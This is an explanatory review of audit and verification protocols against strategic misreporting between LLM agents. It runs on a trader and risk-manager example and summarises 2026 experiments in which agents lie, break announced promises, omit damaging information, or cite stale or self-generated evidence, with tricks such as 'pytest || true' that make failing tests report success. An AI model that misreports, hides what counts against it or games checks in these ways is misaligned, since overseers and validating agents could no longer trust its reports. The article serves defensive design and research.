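# Exchanging verifiable claims between LLM agents: audits and conservative acceptance rules against strategic misreporting

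## What the protocol is and why an explanation is not enough

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as placing an order or calling another program, instead of only answering questions. Developers now combine several such agents in one system, and in some systems one agent proposes an action and another must approve it. The proposing agent usually has more information about the action, which it can share in an explanation. But if it benefits from approval, a false explanation may serve it better than a true one.

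The exchange–audit protocol is a set of rules for that situation. The approving agent bases its decision on claims that a program can compare with a record. It rejects doubtful proposals that lack such claims, and it checks some claims at random, with a penalty for false ones. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) described the protocol in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* and tried it on two LLM agents in a simulated trading firm.

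### The trader and the risk manager

Their pair of agents is a good running example. A trading agent ("the trader") proposes a trade, and a second agent, the risk manager, has to accept or reject it. The firm caps a position's risk at 100 units (the figures here are invented). The trader has worked out the true risk, but the risk manager can tell from the order alone only that the risk will be somewhere near 100.

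If the true figure is 96, the trade complies and may be a hedge, which offsets a risk the firm already carries. If the figure is 108, the trade breaks the rule and the trader may be speculating, taking on new risk for profit. The order looks the same in both cases. Bańka and Chudziak take their own ambiguous cases from this range, using hedges that comply but are no more than 8% below the limits.

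In game-theory terms, the trader is the *proposer* and the risk manager is the *validator*. The true risk is the trader's *private information*, meaning information that bears on the decision and that only one side has. A *payoff* is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent. For an LLM agent, it represents whatever the instructions or training push the model to increase, without implying that the model has wishes or feelings. A *misreport* is a false or misleading claim that the proposer makes because it raises the proposer's payoff, so an honest error does not count. An *equilibrium*, which need not be good for anyone, is a pair of strategies, one for each agent, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy and the validator's beliefs match how the proposer actually behaves.

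### When talk informs and when it cannot

Suppose the trader just writes to the risk manager that the risk will be 96 and that the trade is a hedge, and explains why. Economists call such a message *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". An LLM's explanation is not quite "costless", since Bańka and Chudziak count the tokens (the units of text a model produces), the delay and the computation that could have been used elsewhere. But defending a trade that would put the risk at 108 takes about as many tokens as defending one that would put it at 96, so the resources used don't help the risk manager tell the two apart.

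Cheap talk can still carry information, depending on what the speaker gains from being believed. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show this in *Cheap Talk* with two small payoff tables about an employer and a job applicant. The table below applies their idea to the trade. Half of the trades near the limit comply, and a rejection gives both agents zero.

| True risk | Risk manager's payoff from approval | Trader's payoff from approval if interests align | Trader's payoff from approval if every approval pays |
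|---|---|---|---|
| 96 (within the limit) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 108 (over the limit) | −3 | −1 | +1 |

With no message, approving every trade is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 to the risk manager, so it does better to reject them all and get zero.

Now suppose the trader can send a message and its interests are aligned with the risk manager's, perhaps because the firm docks its reward when a position breaches the limit. A trader at 108 that reported "96" would win approval and lose 1 as a result. So it reports the truth, the risk manager can act on the report, the compliant half of the trades go through, and each agent earns ½ on average. A designer whose agents are in this position can use plain messages without audits.

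In the last column, the trader gains from every approval. It writes "96" whether the trade is at 96 or 108, because at 108 approval brings it 1 and honesty brings 0. Every trade now comes with the same message, so the message leaves the risk manager's odds at one half. Approval is still worth −1, and the risk manager rejects. A better-written explanation would not help, because if some wording won approval at 96, the trader would gain by using it at 108 too. Both agents end up with zero, and the firm loses all its compliant trades near the limit.

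A risk manager that ignores the message may still approve trades. If a share *x* of the trades comply, approving all of them is worth an average of *x* − 3(1 − *x*) per trade, which is positive when *x* exceeds ¾. Above that share, the risk manager will approve every trade, including the breaches. Whether the firm rejects compliant trades or approves breaches therefore depends on the share that comply, and the explanation makes no difference in either case.

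In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) states the general result that no equilibrium is informative if the sender always gains from the same one of two actions. Approve-or-reject decisions have this form when the proposer always gains from approval.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) covers the cases between full alignment and this one. In its model, the better-informed side reports only which band its observation falls in, and the report can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. Suppose the risk manager sets the size of a trade, between 0 and 1, instead of approving or rejecting it. The risk manager does best by granting the size the trade merits, and the trader does best with 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the granted size and its best size, and all merits are equally likely. The risk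 manager could not take exact claims at face value, because the trader would add 0.1 to each, the risk manager would subtract it again, and so on. But the trader can credibly send one of two rough messages, "small" for a merit below 0.3 and "large" for a merit above it, if the risk manager grants the middle of the reported band, 0.15 or 0.65. A trader whose trade merits 0.2 could exaggerate only by saying "large", which would get it 0.65. It does best with 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "small". By the formula in Wolitzky's notes, even two messages stop being credible once the trader's bias, here 0.1, reaches 0.25.

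Cheap talk can still be credible under conflict in one case, when the speaker gains equally from the options it compares. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a trader that submitted two alternative trades and gained equally from either could credibly say which was safer. The result is fragile, as Wolitzky notes. A trader that gained even slightly more from one trade would presumably name that one.

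All of this assumes that the sender lies whenever it gains by lying. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than that, and how often LLM agents lie has to be measured. They also point out that ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium, even between agents with no reason to deceive each other, but they call that outcome absurd for people who share a language. On their account, a sensible listener starts from the literal meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them believed. A trader that gains from every approval has the same reason to want its claim believed at 96 as at 108.

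### The three steps

A message can separate 96 from 108 only if the sender faces a larger penalty when it is false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes a scale from cheap talk to *verifiable disclosure*, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Between these extremes, the sender can lie but faces a penalty, for instance because an authority audits at random and punishes any lies it finds.

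Bańka and Chudziak's protocol belongs in that middle stretch. It splits the explanation into a set of claims and a short free text. A *claim* is a statement in a fixed format that a program can compare with the *ground truth*, the record of the facts. Their trader can make four claims, which state its intent (hedge or speculate), whether the risk is within the limit, whether the net delta is within bounds, and how confident it is. Delta measures how much the position's value changes with the price of the underlying asset. The free text supplies context, but the decision is meant to rest on the claims. Kartik mentions a human parallel in which a firm files an earnings figure that is costly to manipulate and adds explanations that cost nothing.

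The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The proposer sends the action together with its claims and the text.
2. The validator may audit. It does so with a probability *q*, the audit rate, and compares up to *B* claims, the audit budget, with the ground truth. The audit ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result.
3. The validator accepts after a pass and rejects after a fail. In ambiguous cases it also rejects when the claims are missing or the check is inconclusive. A proposal whose reported figures lie comfortably inside the limits can go through without these conditions.

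The steps don't specify what happens without an audit, which is the case for seven proposals in ten at an audit rate of 0.3. The validator then relies on the claims as the proposer stated them, and approves the trade if the required claims are present and have the right content. Most approvals at that rate would therefore rest on unchecked claims, and any trust they deserve comes from the possibility of an audit.

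This is easy for the trader at 96, which declares a hedge, answers yes to the two questions about limits, adds a line about the exposure the trade offsets, and usually gets approval. At 108, it must either leave out the risk claim, say truthfully that the trade is over the limit, or say falsely that the trade is within it.

### What each part contributes

The acceptance rule prevents the first of those choices. Without it, the trader at 108 could write that the position is "prudently sized for current conditions" and leave the claims blank. Even an auditor that checked every trade would never catch a lie, because it would have nothing to compare with the record. Default rejection makes the trader state claims specific enough to check.

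The rule does not prevent misreporting by itself. If nobody ever audits, the trader at 108 answers yes to the question about the limit, just as it wrote "96" before. An unchecked yes in a form is also cheap talk, so the risk manager faces the same problem as in the table above, even though the messages are tidier.

Deterring a false yes requires both an audit and a penalty. Without a penalty, a trader that fails an audit is rejected and gets a payoff of zero, the same as for a blank or truthful claim, so any chance of going undetected makes the lie worth trying. With a penalty, the trader at 108 still gets zero from silence or the truth, but risks a loss if it lies. Lying stops being worthwhile once detection is likely enough, and the penalty large enough, that the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

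When that holds, compliant trades pass and the trader does not attach false claims to noncompliant ones. The risk manager recovers the ½ it earned under aligned interests, less the cost of the audits, even though the trader still gains from every approval. The arrangement also disadvantages honest proposers, because a compliant trade near the limit that arrives without claims is rejected just as a bad one would be. Bańka and Chudziak call this the cost of silence.

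### Where the parts come from

Default rejection comes from the theory of disclosure, which economists developed from 1981 on for cases such as sales. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews these "persuasion games", in which sellers choose what verifiable information to show. In the core argument, known as unravelling, the seller with the best evidence shows it. The sellers who stay silent then look worse on average, so the best of them gains by showing its evidence too. This repeats until buyers can take silence as a sign of the worst evidence. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) uses the term "skepticism" for the way buyers attribute any gap in the evidence to something unfavourable.

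The protocol turns that inference into a fixed rule, and fixing the rule in advance may itself matter. In the cheap-talk models, the receiver cannot commit in advance to a decision rule, and Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible when it can. A validator that runs as a program can commit fairly easily, provided nobody can persuade it to break its rule.

The audit and the penalty come from the study of law enforcement and taxes. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* revisits the model he and Michael Allingham published in 1972, in which a taxpayer treats unreported income like a risky investment, saving money if nobody checks and paying extra if somebody does. Evasion in the model falls when either the probability of detection or the penalty rises. The economist Rablen traces the approach to Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of optimal law enforcement. Others applied similar reasoning to insurance,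 where the insurer can verify a loss only at a cost. The ordinary tax return is probably the closest familiar equivalent of the whole protocol, since it has required fields, occasional audits and fines.

Machine learning researchers studied audits against misreporting before LLM agents appeared. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies people who may misstate their features to an algorithm that allocates social services. In that setting, a good audit policy is much simpler to find when everyone above a threshold gets the service than when people compete for a fixed number of places. Approving trades one by one against a limit resembles the threshold case.

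The combination of required claims and random audits between LLM agents appears to date from 2026. Bańka and Chudziak's paper came out in April of that year. They present their contribution as a mechanism that developers can implement and do not claim a new equilibrium theorem. In October, *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used random audits for a related purpose, to settle payments to LLM agents for the beliefs they report.

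## How far LLM agents misreport when nothing checks them

The cheap-talk models assume that a sender lies whenever it benefits from lying. If LLM agents are more honest than that, a designer can skip the claims and audits and let the trader explain itself in free text. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, all using LLM agents whose messages are cheap talk. None includes an agent that has to approve another's action, so the evidence about the trader and the risk manager is indirect.

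### An adviser that adds its own bias

The nearest match is *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which has one sender, one receiver and messages in unrestricted text. It tested eight models on the previous section's game about the size of a trade, where theory allows only rough messages such as "small" and "large". Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and wrote to a receiver, which then picked a number. The sender's bias towards a higher pick ranged from 0 to 0.12.

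The models reported a precise number, the true value plus their bias. For a true value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, the typical message was "0.62". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of that sum, and with no bias the reports were exact. Prompts that stressed honesty produced almost the same messages as prompts that told the model to maximise its own payoff.

The study measured how much a receiver could learn from the messages and did not count lies. The game gave the messages no fixed meaning, so "0.62" could be a false report of the true number or a request for the pick that suits the sender.

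The senders gained nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver was a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true numbers, and it had in effect learned to subtract the bias. A receiver that took "0.62" literally would have given the sender its best possible outcome. An LLM risk manager with no record of the trader's past accuracy is probably closer to that literal receiver.

The models were open in these tests but may still be capable of strategic vagueness. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the prompt gave the number of bands that theory predicts, these four stated a correct band in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Vagueness raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, again because of the fitted receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out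 that their results therefore cannot show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender. It would benefit a trader at 108, for example, if the risk manager accepted phrases like "prudently sized".

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises about future actions. They gave each model the rules of a game, told it which action it had publicly announced, listed the other players' announcements, and asked what it would actually do. They counted any action that differed from the announcement as a lie. Across six one-shot games and nine models, the agents broke their promise in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

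That average is less alarming than it sounds, because the experimenters chose the announcements and tested every possible one, including many that no sensible player would make. Three of the games had two options and three had six. An agent that ignored its own announcement would break it in half of the cases with two options and five-sixths of the cases with six, for an average of two-thirds. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%, so the promise apparently made no difference to its choices. Seven of the other eight models broke fewer, which suggests that the promise had some effect on them. The average shows how weakly an assigned promise binds a model, but much less about how often a model would set out to deceive.

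The models' written reasoning is consistent with this interpretation. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and most models usually did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

The models broke promises in 72.9% of cases where doing so benefited them and harmed nobody, compared with 38.4% where it benefited them at the group's expense. Group size made no difference. Models varied widely around the 38.4% average. In one game, players can put tokens into a shared pool, which benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke every promise to contribute, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

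### Lies that the agents planned

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and acted, then saw what the others had done. For each model, the table shows one game in which the model seldom broke its announcements and one in which it often did. All five agents ran on the same model.

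| Model | Seldom broken | Often broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, where pay depends on the lowest effort in the group | 96.7%, where diners split a bill equally |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0%, where pay depends on the lowest effort in the group | 61.9%, where one player must bear a cost or all lose |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, where a lake collapses if the group overfishes | 98.6%, where a bar is pleasant only if under half the group goes |

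No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In the conditions with the most lying, over 90% of the broken announcements matched a lie already written in the agent's private plan. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. According to the paper, a written plan also may not reflect how the model actually chooses, and the reported rates should not be cited as estimates for deployed systems.

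In some games, agents lied less with experience. In the bill-splitting game, Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 agents in the same game stayed above 90% for all ten rounds. In the game where somebody must volunteer, their rate rose from 10% to more than 30%.

Agents can also break most of their announcements without doing harm. In the bill-splitting game, five Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each per round, while the GPT agents, who did the opposite, earned 2.00.

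The worst outcomes came from mixing models. In the bill-splitting game, one Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to act on the others' announcements, and the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish whatever anyone announced. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last, after seeing more messages. A designer who runs the trader and the risk manager on different models should therefore test that pair, because good behaviour among agents on the same model is weak evidence of how the two models will behave together.

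### Threats, betrayals and reputation

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of up to 40 turns in which twenty GPT-5 mini agents build industry and weapons, attack their neighbours and use up a shared natural resource. Each agent can declare whom it will attack next turn, if anyone, and a declaration counted as a lie if the agent's next action did not match it. Lies made up 44% of declarations when the prompt gave no permission to lie and 65% when it did. Some of these may have been honest changes of plan, since a turn passes between the declaration and the action.

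Most of the lies were empty threats or attacks on a neighbour other than the one named. Permission to lie raised the share of declarations that named the wrong target from 17% to 34%. Promises of peace followed by an attack stayed between about 0.4% and 2% of declarations.

In some runs, the agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been so far. The overall rate of lying stayed about the same, although betrayals, already rare, became rarer. The information did help preserve the shared resource. When the prompt gave no permission to lie, 54% of the resource remained at the end, compared with 40% in runs without the information. The agents may have learned whom to ignore. This is thin evidence, from only one model and few runs per condition, but it gives no reason to expect that a reputation score alone would make a trader truthful.

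### Where unchecked talk helps

Two studies of smaller models found benefits from the same kind of talk. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (February 2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In half the conditions, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round, with a warning in the prompt to read them cautiously. With messages, the average cooperation rate changed more smoothly from round to round for most combinations of model and background story. For Qwen 2.5 7B with a neutral story, the typical deviation from a smooth curve fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

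In September, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) extended this to four games, with conflict between players ranging from strong to none. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play more stable in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less stable in five, all of which used a story about social life or teams. Messages also raised agents' scores by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, in games scored from 0 to 5.

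It isn't clear how much of the messages' benefit came from their content. Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text and recalculated the probability of a switch. For Falcon 3 7B, the irrelevant text reduced that probability by 4.8 percentage points and the real message by 4.4. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the reductions were 7.4 and 12.9 points. Without messages, the Qwen and Granite agents switched in more than 90% of rounds, even in a game where one action is best for both players whatever the other does. Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting a habit that larger models might not have.

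### Why the results differ

The two groups of studies measured different things. Lore and Heydari's studies recorded whether agents kept to an action, not whether their messages were true. False messages can still make play more consistent, as with the Llama agents that announced one dish and reliably ordered the other.

Aligned interests explain some of the variation in lying. In the game where pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, a player gains when the others know what it will really do. Claude always did what it announced in this game, and the GPT and Llama agents lied less as the rounds went on. By contrast, in the bill-splitting game, anyone who believes a false announcement and orders the cheap dish subsidises the liar. But aligned interests do not explain the steadying effect, which was about as large in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.8 points) as in the game without conflict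 (43.5).

Whether a game was repeated does not explain the difference in results either, since repeated games produced both the steadier play and some of the highest rates of lying. After each round, the agents in *When Agents Lie* learned, without having to check, whether every announcement had been true. A risk manager that approves a trade at 108 may never get that information. Because lying persisted through ten rounds of full disclosure in some games, a designer should not count on repetition to stop it where the truth stays hidden.

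The trader's position resembles the bill-splitting game because the trader gains at the risk manager's expense when it is believed. A designer has good reason to use the protocol when one agent can gain this way and the validator cannot observe the truth directly. Plain messages are probably enough for two agents that only need to avoid duplicating work.

### False statements, omissions, broken promises and errors

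These experiments use "lie" for several kinds of failure, and a check deals with each of them differently.

| Failure | Example | What a check can do |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The trader calculates 108 and reports 96 | Compare the report with the risk record |
| Omission | The trader describes the hedge and leaves out the risk | Require the figure, since there is no statement to compare |
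| Broken promise | The trader promises to close the position by evening and keeps it open | Compare the promise with the trade log later, since no record exists at the time of approval |
| Honest error | The trader reports 96 because it used yesterday's prices | Find the mismatch, without showing what caused it |

An auditor who checks only whether an agent's statements are true can miss what it omits. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) studies omission in Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. One villager, the Seer, can look up a player's role each night. Normally, 53% of the Seer's statements revealed its own role or whom it had looked up. When the experimenters changed its goal to its own survival, the share fell to 37%.

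An audit that punishes every mismatch also punishes honest errors. Even when a single report isn't enough to distinguish an honest error from a misreport, the pattern across many reports can help.

### Signs in a system's logs

Checking for most of the signs below requires the true figures for a sample of past decisions, such as 200 approved trades near the limit. The numbers in the examples are invented.

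- Mistakes favour approval. Old prices should make the trader overstate the risk about as often as understate it. If 38 of 40 wrong reports understate it, misreporting is a likely cause. A faulty formula could do the same, but it would also distort reports on trades far from the limit, where the trader gains nothing from a lower figure.
- Reports differ from the record by a steady amount, as in the adviser game. A simple rule that extracts the stated figure is the safest way to look for this. Hasani Balyani and colleagues first used a fitted program that badly misread some of GPT-5.5's messages, and they discovered the mistake by checking the text directly.
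- Explanations read the same whether the trade complies or not. The text then tells the risk manager nothing, and with the payoffs in the previous section, approval loses money on average if fewer than 150 of the 200 trades comply.
- Details disappear near the limit. A trader that gives exact figures at 60 and writes only about "current conditions" at 108 may be leaving out what would count against it.
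- Promises do not match later actions. It helps to record how they fail as well as how often. When Bhandary and colleagues told their agents how much of the shared resource was left, the rate of lying hardly changed, but empty threats became more common and attacks on the wrong target less so.
- The trader's private working contradicts its message. A calculation that ends at 108 beside a message that says 96 is strong evidence of a misreport. Finding no such contradiction proves little, since most of the reasoning behind broken promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did not mention the breach.
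- Actions change while the talk stays the same. In Werewolf, a player called the Doctor can protect one person each night. With survival as its goal, the Doctor running on Qwen 3.5 protected itself 38% of the time instead of 5.7%, although Fauchard and colleagues found that changed goals left little trace in what players said publicly.

The agents' own trust ratings are a poor substitute for these checks. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents in the bill-splitting game, trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale. The agents had begun announcing the expensive dish truthfully, but they kept ordering it and still earned 2.00 per round.

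## Writing claims that a machine can check

Before anyone can audit an explanation, the designer has to turn the parts that matter into statements that a record can contradict. Suppose the trader sends this to the risk manager:

> These options hedge our airline shares. They leave the position's risk at 96, under the limit of 100, and our net delta within bounds. Markets are calm, and I am 90% confident that the hedge will hold.

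The designer can take each part in turn and ask whether the risk manager would decide differently if that part were false. The remark about calm markets can stay in the free text, because the risk figure already reflects how much prices have been moving. The other statements affect the decision, and for each of them the designer needs to name four things:

- the format, such as a number with a unit and a time, or a choice from a fixed list
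- the exact record that serves as ground truth
- who controls that record, including anyone who can change it
- the program that compares the two, and how large a difference it tolerates.

If any of these is missing, the statement is still cheap talk.

### The four claims of the trading example

The table applies this test to the four claims that Bańka and Chudziak gave their trader, as they would work in a real firm.

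| Claim | Format | Ground truth | Who controls the record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk within limit | Yes or no | The risk system's figure and the firm's limit | Risk department | Is the figure 100 or less? |
| Net delta within bounds | Yes or no | The firm's positions, valued at current prices | Risk department | Is the delta inside the bounds? |
| Intent | Hedge or speculate | None | Nobody | None |
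| Confidence | A probability | The results of many similar trades | Whoever keeps the trade log | Do trades rated 90% succeed about 90% of the time? |

The two numerical claims pass, provided that the trader cannot write to the risk system. A designer can improve them by asking for the figure as well as the yes or no. "Yes" is true at both 60 and 96, but a stated figure lets an auditor see how far off a report is and whether the errors always favour approval. The program then needs a tolerance, so that an honest trader does not fail if prices move the risk from 96.0 to 96.4 between the claim and the audit. It should still compare the risk system's own figure with the limit, or a trader at 100.4 could use the tolerance to get under the limit of 100.

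A machine cannot check a trader's stated intent without a record of the true one. Bańka and Chudziak's audits had this record only because their software assigned each trade a true intent when it generated the case. A firm has no such record, and if it asked the trader, it would only get another statement from the trader. The designer can replace the claim about intent with one about the trade's effect, such as "this trade reduces our net exposure to airline shares". If the firm's delta in those shares is 500 before the trade and 50 after it, the claim is true, whatever the trader intended. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that an institution could prioritize checking one core claim, such as intent, but outside a simulation, intent would be the hardest of the four to check.

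Stated confidence has to be checked differently because one result cannot refute it. A trader that honestly reports well-calibrated 90% confidence will still be wrong in about one trade in ten. Checking such reports takes a scoring rule and many trades, so a single stated probability should not count towards approval.

### Pramana: a fixed check for each type of claim

Both numerical claims depend on a lookup that anyone can repeat. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for such lookups. An agent attaches a record to each output that matters, stating what it claims, on what grounds, and when. Each claim is one of four types.

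| Type | What the agent records | How a program checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Value, unit, method, uncertainty and the source's address | Fetches the source and compares the value | The risk is 96 |
| Citation | The source's address, the exact words and the time of retrieval | Fetches the source and looks for the words | The policy sets a limit of 100 |
| Inference | Premises, conclusion and a named rule | Applies the rule to the premises again | 96 is below 100, so the trade complies |
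| Analogy | A similar earlier case, ideally with a similarity score | Calculates the similarity again | The trade resembles last March's hedge |

Each type of claim has a verify function, which takes the claim and the source and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For measurements and citations, the function is deterministic and doesn't use an LLM, so an auditor can repeat the check months later with the same claim and source and get the same result.

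The record includes a *hash* of the source, a short code that a program computes from the content and that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a fresh copy of the risk policy gives a different hash, the program must reject the citation. A firm that updates its policies therefore has to keep the old versions, or the program will reject honest citations of them.

Checks on inferences and analogies are deterministic only when they use a fixed rule or formula. If a commercial LLM does the checking, it may answer differently the second time, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The auditor can then see what the LLM received and how it answered, but may not be able to reproduce the verdict. For analogies, if the agent records no similarity score, the function returns "verified" as long as the calculation produces a score, even a very low one. Kadaboina advises regulated firms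 to require a recorded score.

The format leaves the designer to decide who controls the record. A trader that can publish its own risk file can write 96 in it, cite the file and pass the check. Kadaboina acknowledges that Pramana makes such a fabricated source visible to an auditor but does not prevent the fabrication.

Kadaboina's tests mostly check that the design is consistent. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, went through 38,563 states of three small models. It found no violations of the design's rules, such as the rule that a claim reaches a final verdict at most once. The software also passed 84 tests. Neither result shows how often the format would stop a lying agent.

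The alternative is to have LLMs review the work, which Kadaboina tested in a pilot study on 100 programming problems, each with a correct solution and one containing a planted bug. A majority vote of three different models from one company caught 98% of the bugs but also flagged 27% of the correct solutions. Three copies of one model caught as many bugs but flagged 51% of the correct solutions. Some of these flags were probably justified, because some "correct" solutions had defects that the tests missed. Kadaboina also chose the reviewers' prompt on problems that overlapped with the test set. Still, a validator with error rates like these would turn away many honest proposals, which is a good reason to use a lookup wherever a record exists.

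### PCM: records that the agent cannot write

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a design for dealing with the trader that writes its own risk file. A separate service, the *signer*, holds all the cryptographic keys and keeps a log that agents can't write to. An agent that wants to prove a claim has to attach records from that log.

In Ghosh's running example, agent A asks agent B to refund 120 dollars on order 81. It goes as follows.

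1. A asks the signer for permission to request refunds of up to 200 dollars, on order 81 only, for one hour. The signer logs the request and puts it to a person, Alice. She approves these exact terms, and the signer logs her answer and issues a signed permission, called a *grant*.
2. A writes the refund request and attaches the grant. It adds the claim that Alice approved, with three log records as evidence: A's original call, the question to Alice and her answer.
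3. The signer signs the whole message as coming from A, and adds the time and a number that it uses only once.
4. B's program checks the format and the signature. It then checks that the message is addressed to B and is not a copy of an earlier one.
5. The program compares the request with the grant. The amount is under 200 dollars, the order is 81 and the hour has not run out.
6. The program computes the hash of each record and uses a signed summary of the log to confirm that the records are in it. It also checks that the three records refer to one another and that Alice's approval covers this request.
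7. Everything matches, so B's program accepts the message.

If A asks for 500 dollars instead, the program rejects the message because the amount violates the grant. If A changes one record, the program rejects the message because the hash no longer matches. If A adds that "the refund tests passed" but attaches no evidence, the program marks this claim as unproven.

The log also records who reported each result. If A runs the tests itself and reports a pass, the logged report does not prove the claim. A program that A does not control has to run the tests and report the result. In the trading firm, the risk system, not the trader, has to calculate the 96 and send it to the log.

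Some of Ghosh's rules close loopholes in the wording of claims. The command "pytest || true" runs a set of software tests and reports success even if they fail, so a genuine record could show that it "succeeded". PCM treats any claim based on such a command as failed. Agents also choose the names of their own calls, so A could get Alice to approve a harmless file read named "refund-81-approved" and cite that approval later. PCM requires all three linked records to prevent this.

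An agent can pass a grant to another agent if the grant's terms allow it, and may narrow the grant but not widen it. An agent with a transferable version of A's grant could let another agent request up to 150 dollars on order 81 for the next half hour. It could not raise the amount, extend the time or drop the condition about the order. The requests that the new grant allows must be a subset of those that the old one allowed. The program checks each condition separately, so it rejects some harmless rewordings. "At least 81 and at most 81" allows the same order number as "exactly 81", but PCM does not accept it as a replacement.

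A grant limits what the agent can do even if all its claims are false. A firm could grant the trader permission to trade only airline shares, up to a maximum size, until the end of the day. PCM has no way to withdraw a grant early, so the signer limits the original one to 24 hours.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the software. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records and widened grants. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. In all ten, the evidence was genuine but out of date. In five of them, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. A trader whose risk had risen to 108 could likewise cite the morning's genuine record of 96. Ghosh's remedy is for the receiver to refuse evidence older than a set number of seconds or minutes.

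Ghosh set four hypotheses in advance, and two failed. These were that PCM would accept no lies and that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%). In the two it could not prove, an agent truthfully said that it had reached a website, but the site had returned an error and the log recorded the visit as a failure. The other two hypotheses held. Claims that rested only on the agent's own report always stayed unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message.

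The 1.4% acceptance rate is probably lower than a designer should expect against new kinds of lies. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies (3.3%). Ghosh then fixed several of the faults this revealed and repeated the test with more messages. The lies also came from Ghosh's own list, so the test can't show what an LLM agent would find if it searched for a way around the rules. PCM also depends on the signer's key staying secret, because anyone who obtains it can forge messages, grants and records.

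A check takes about a millisecond, and an honest sender waits about one second for its records to become available.

### Who sent it, whether it follows the rules, and whether it is true

Many agents exchange messages through two public standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other, hand over tasks and negotiate. Both standardise how messages travel but don't give the receiver a way to check whether a message is true.

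A signature shows who sent a message but not whether the claim in it is true, so a trader whose true figure is 108 can sign "96". Ghosh's comparison suggests that signatures help little when the sender is lying. A receiver that used plain A2A would accept all 712 lies, and one that checked the sender's signature and looked for repeated messages would accept 682. Ghosh modelled these receivers from the published specifications and did not run the real systems, but the result follows from the design because the liar holds a valid key.

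A different kind of program can check whether a message follows the protocol. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built one for negotiations over A2A. It sits between the agents and tests each message against a list of rules. In bargaining, the turn number must go up by one, the shares of each good must not add up to more than the whole, and no agent may change the deadline. In an auction, each bidder first sends a hash of its bid and later reveals the bid, which must match the hash, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the program adds a note and passes it on.

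In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction, agents could follow the rules without bidding truthfully. Three agents bid for one item, which was worth 90 to the agent that valued it most. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which no bidder can gain by misstating its value. They ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, all under the checking program. The winner bid exactly 90 every time with one model but only once with the other, where the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent that valued the item most won all 60 auctions, so the outcomes did not reveal this difference between the models.

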